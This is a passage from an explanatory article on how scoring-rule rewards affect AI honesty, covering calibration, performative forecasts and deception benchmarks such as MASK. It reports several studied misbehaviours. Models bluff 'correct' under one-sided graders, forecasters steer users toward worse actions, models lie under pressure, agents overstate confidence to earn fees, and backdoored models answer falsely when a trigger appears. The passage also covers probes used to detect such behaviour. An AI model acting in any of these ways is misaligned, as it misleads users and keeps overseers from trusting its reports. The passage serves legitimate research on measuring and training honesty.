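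Human readers may be influenced in the same way. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt and asked which they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of comparisons, people chose the answer that the model had said it could defend more firmly. The answers may have differed in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that firmness persuaded people.

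Some graders can check only one of two verdicts. Tests, for example, can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a reward that gives the model $b$ (here a reward, not the error rate above) whenever it calls a program correct, and $r$ when it calls the program buggy and supplies an input that makes it fail. On a buggy program, the model still earns $b$ for falsely answering "correct". If it finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should persist when $pr$ exceeds $b$.

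Experiments tested this prediction on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. Many runs below the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, and no run above it did. One coding model found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so with equal rewards, bluffing would have had a higher expected reward. Rewarding the honest verdict much more caused the opposite error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

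On one of the logic tasks, a probe that the researchers had fitted before training could still read the right verdict from the model's activations after its honesty had collapsed, so training had not erased that information. Adding a scoring rule for stated confidence would not have helped, because when a grader accepts every verdict of "correct", a model scores best by stating 100% confidence in it.

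### When the forecast changes the outcome

The rain forecaster can't influence whether it rains. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this condition to McCarthy's 1956 paper, which assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying the forecaster could influence the event. A widely read forecast of a bank run violates this assumption, because customers may withdraw their money when they see it.

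Suppose that publishing a forecast $q$ makes the probability of an event $0.2 + 0.5q$. The expected Brier loss is still the squared difference between the forecast and this probability, plus the variance of the event.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
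| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected loss is $0.2 + 0.1q$, so the best forecast is 0, even though the event then has a probability of 0.2. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability it produces. Unlike in the rain example, the uncertainty term here depends on the forecast, and forecasting 0 instead of 0.4 reduces that term by more than it adds in error. The log score rules out a forecast of 0, but its best forecast is about 0.18, which gives the event a probability of about 0.29.

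Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for any strictly proper rule, there is a situation where exactly one forecast matches the probability it brings about, but another forecast scores better. If the influence of forecasts on events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the resulting probability, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0.

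The error is small when the influence is weak. For the Brier score with two outcomes, their bound implies that the best forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the slope of the influence. The slope in the example is 0.5, so the error is at most 0.25. With a slope of 0.1, it would be at most 0.05.

With two outcomes, a specially designed proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small by penalizing mistakes vastly more in some parts of the scale than in others. A model trained on it might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities.

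Accuracy may not be enough even when a forecast comes true. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each bring about the probability they state. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score does not favor the forecast that keeps the bank open.

Most of the forecasting studies trained models on past events. This gives a model no incentive to influence the outcome, because the outcome was already fixed when the model made its forecast. The incentive appears if a developer publishes each sampled forecast and scores it on what happens next. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that a model trained only on historical data might still choose forecasts for their effects once it is in use and can influence events.

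### Setting forecasters against each other

One way to remove a forecast's influence on the event it predicts is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the user might take. If a forecast affects events only through the user's choice of action, the probability of an event given each action doesn't depend on the forecast. But the forecaster can still influence which action the user picks.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has 25%. The user takes whichever action the forecaster says is more likely to turn out well, and the forecaster gets the log score for that action only. If the forecaster is honest, the user picks A and the expected loss is 0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the user picks B, and an honest forecast for B has an expected loss of 0.56. The forecaster does better by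 steering the user to the worse action because B's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier question then raises every score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Suppose one forecaster makes the false 20% claim about A while a second honestly gives A 50%, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The user picks A, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.22 lower on average than the honest one.

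Hudson proves that at any equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report, the user takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. The proof requires that the forecasters know the same true probabilities and forecast separately for each action, and that the user follows a suitable decision rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast. The basic version gives forecasters no strict incentive to be accurate about actions the user doesn't take.

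The equilibrium condition is important because two forecasters who tell the same lie both score zero, as two honest ones would. The shared lie is not an equilibrium, because either forecaster could gain by contradicting the other. Two copies of one model might be slow to learn this if their forecasts always agreed.

The experiments used small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to steer the user, and their forecasts became less accurate across the full set of actions. When models competed, accuracy kept improving, and competition largely removed steering that a model had already learned. Nobody has shown that competition works for a language model forecasting real events, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists zero-sum scoring as a potential solution.

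### Statements that nobody scores

A confidence reward covers only the claims it grades. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement helps with anxiety, and the model replies, with 99% confidence, that one trial found a benefit. The statement may be true and the confidence accurate, but if five other trials found no benefit and the model leaves them out, the user comes away with a false belief.

Scoring every claim separately could even encourage a model to omit uncertain but relevant claims. Under RLCR, a claim with a 99% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.98 if the model reports its confidence honestly, while one with a 60% chance receives 0.36. If the model has room for only a few claims, it maximizes its reward by choosing safe ones and leaving out a likely but uncertain side effect.

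Tests of deception have the same gap. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for false statements, but only 18% test for omission and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Other failures can't be detected from a single answer. Pres and colleagues point out that a sycophantic reply can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite opinion.

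*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from being wrong. The researchers first put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask it neutral questions about the same matter to establish what it consistently claims to be true. The model counts as lying if its first statement conflicts with its neutral answer, and as inaccurate if its neutral answer is false. A model that repeats a misconception it consistently holds is therefore inaccurate but honest.

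Lying was common among the models of early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A good calibration score doesn't show that a model is honest, since researchers normally measure calibration without giving the model any reason to mislead.

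Honesty scores vary widely among later models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, while Code World Model scored about 45%, similar to the other models in the comparison.

MASK covers only outright falsehoods and doesn't count evasion as lying. It also checks only one proposition in each scenario. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a scenario about whether church staff know of rodents in the building, and reports that models often lie about something other than the chosen proposition. This matters more for deciding whether a particular response is a lie than for comparing models. Liars' Bench, a later collection described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), includes omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths.

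### When other rewards favour overstatement

Even a perfectly graded confidence reward can lose out to another incentive. Suppose a model trained with RLCR also earns a bonus of $kq$, because users or a reward model like confident answers. Its expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2 + kq,$$

which is highest at $q = p + k/2$ (or at 1, if that is lower). With $k = 0.2$, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by claiming 80%.

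Scoring only some answers makes this worse. Without a bonus, honesty is still best when a developer scores a random share $s$ of the answers, because this only multiplies the expected reward by $s$. But if every answer earns the bonus, the overstatement grows to $k/(2s)$. A bonus of $k = 0.02$ adds one percentage point when the developer scores every answer and ten when the developer scores a tenth of them.

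In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a model whose only incentive was a fee, earned whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded. The model reported its confidence before the user decided. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so ignorance couldn't explain a wrong report. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

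The model had to weigh each fee against its reputation, but reputation doesn't enforce complete honesty. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game. If users believed every agent was honest, they would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so an agent could exaggerate without losing their trust.

These results don't show how a model trained with a scoring rule would behave under the same pressure. The direct test would be to run MASK or the confidence game on the same model before and after RLCR. Published evaluations of RLCR mostly measure accuracy and calibration, so the question of how it affects lying is still open.

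There is some reason for optimism, because in one experiment, training a model to admit small factual errors generalized to a very different kind of admission. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it sometimes gave a false answer and then truthfully said whether the answer had been true. To test the model, they gave it hidden objectives, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep them secret. Before the training, it always denied having a hidden objective when asked. Afterward, its answers revealed almost perfectly whether it had one, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98.

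That experiment used supervised examples of admitting errors, not a scoring rule, and the model still pursued the hidden objectives. Stating 60% confidence in an answer also differs from admitting that an earlier statement was false, so calibration training might not generalize in the same way.

A model's stated confidence can also help reveal a lie. Asad and colleagues had models rate, within each response, how likely their answer was to be factually correct. On MASK, Qwen3-32B tended to rate the false statements it made under pressure as probably untrue, though it had not been instructed to lie. Low ratings separated its deceptive responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86.

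But this didn't work on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with that trigger gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. A confidence reward would penalize such ratings only if the trigger appeared in the scored questions.

### What these rewards do for honesty

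When someone can check the outcome, a scoring-rule reward removes a known incentive to overstate confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so even a slight preference for confident prose elsewhere in training can lead the model to claim certainty. Under RLCR, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and -0.40 if it claims certainty. The model can still give its best guess, but it has to state its low confidence to get the higher expected reward.

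This narrow kind of honesty is useful because many of the false statements users see are guesses rather than lies in MASK's sense. Training for it also doesn't require the developer to know what the model believes, only to have a grader and a formula that doesn't reward deliberate wrong answers.

The reward also trains the model to give users a number that they can test. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, with a standard deviation of three if errors are independent. Only 75 right answers would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Users can't test "I'm fairly sure" in this way because it doesn't specify how often the model should be right.

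Users can run this check with a better grader than the one used in training. In the earlier example, persuasive writing led the model to claim 84.5% confidence in answers that were right 70% of the time. Carefully checking 100 such answers would usually reveal the difference, even in a field where checking every answer would cost too much.
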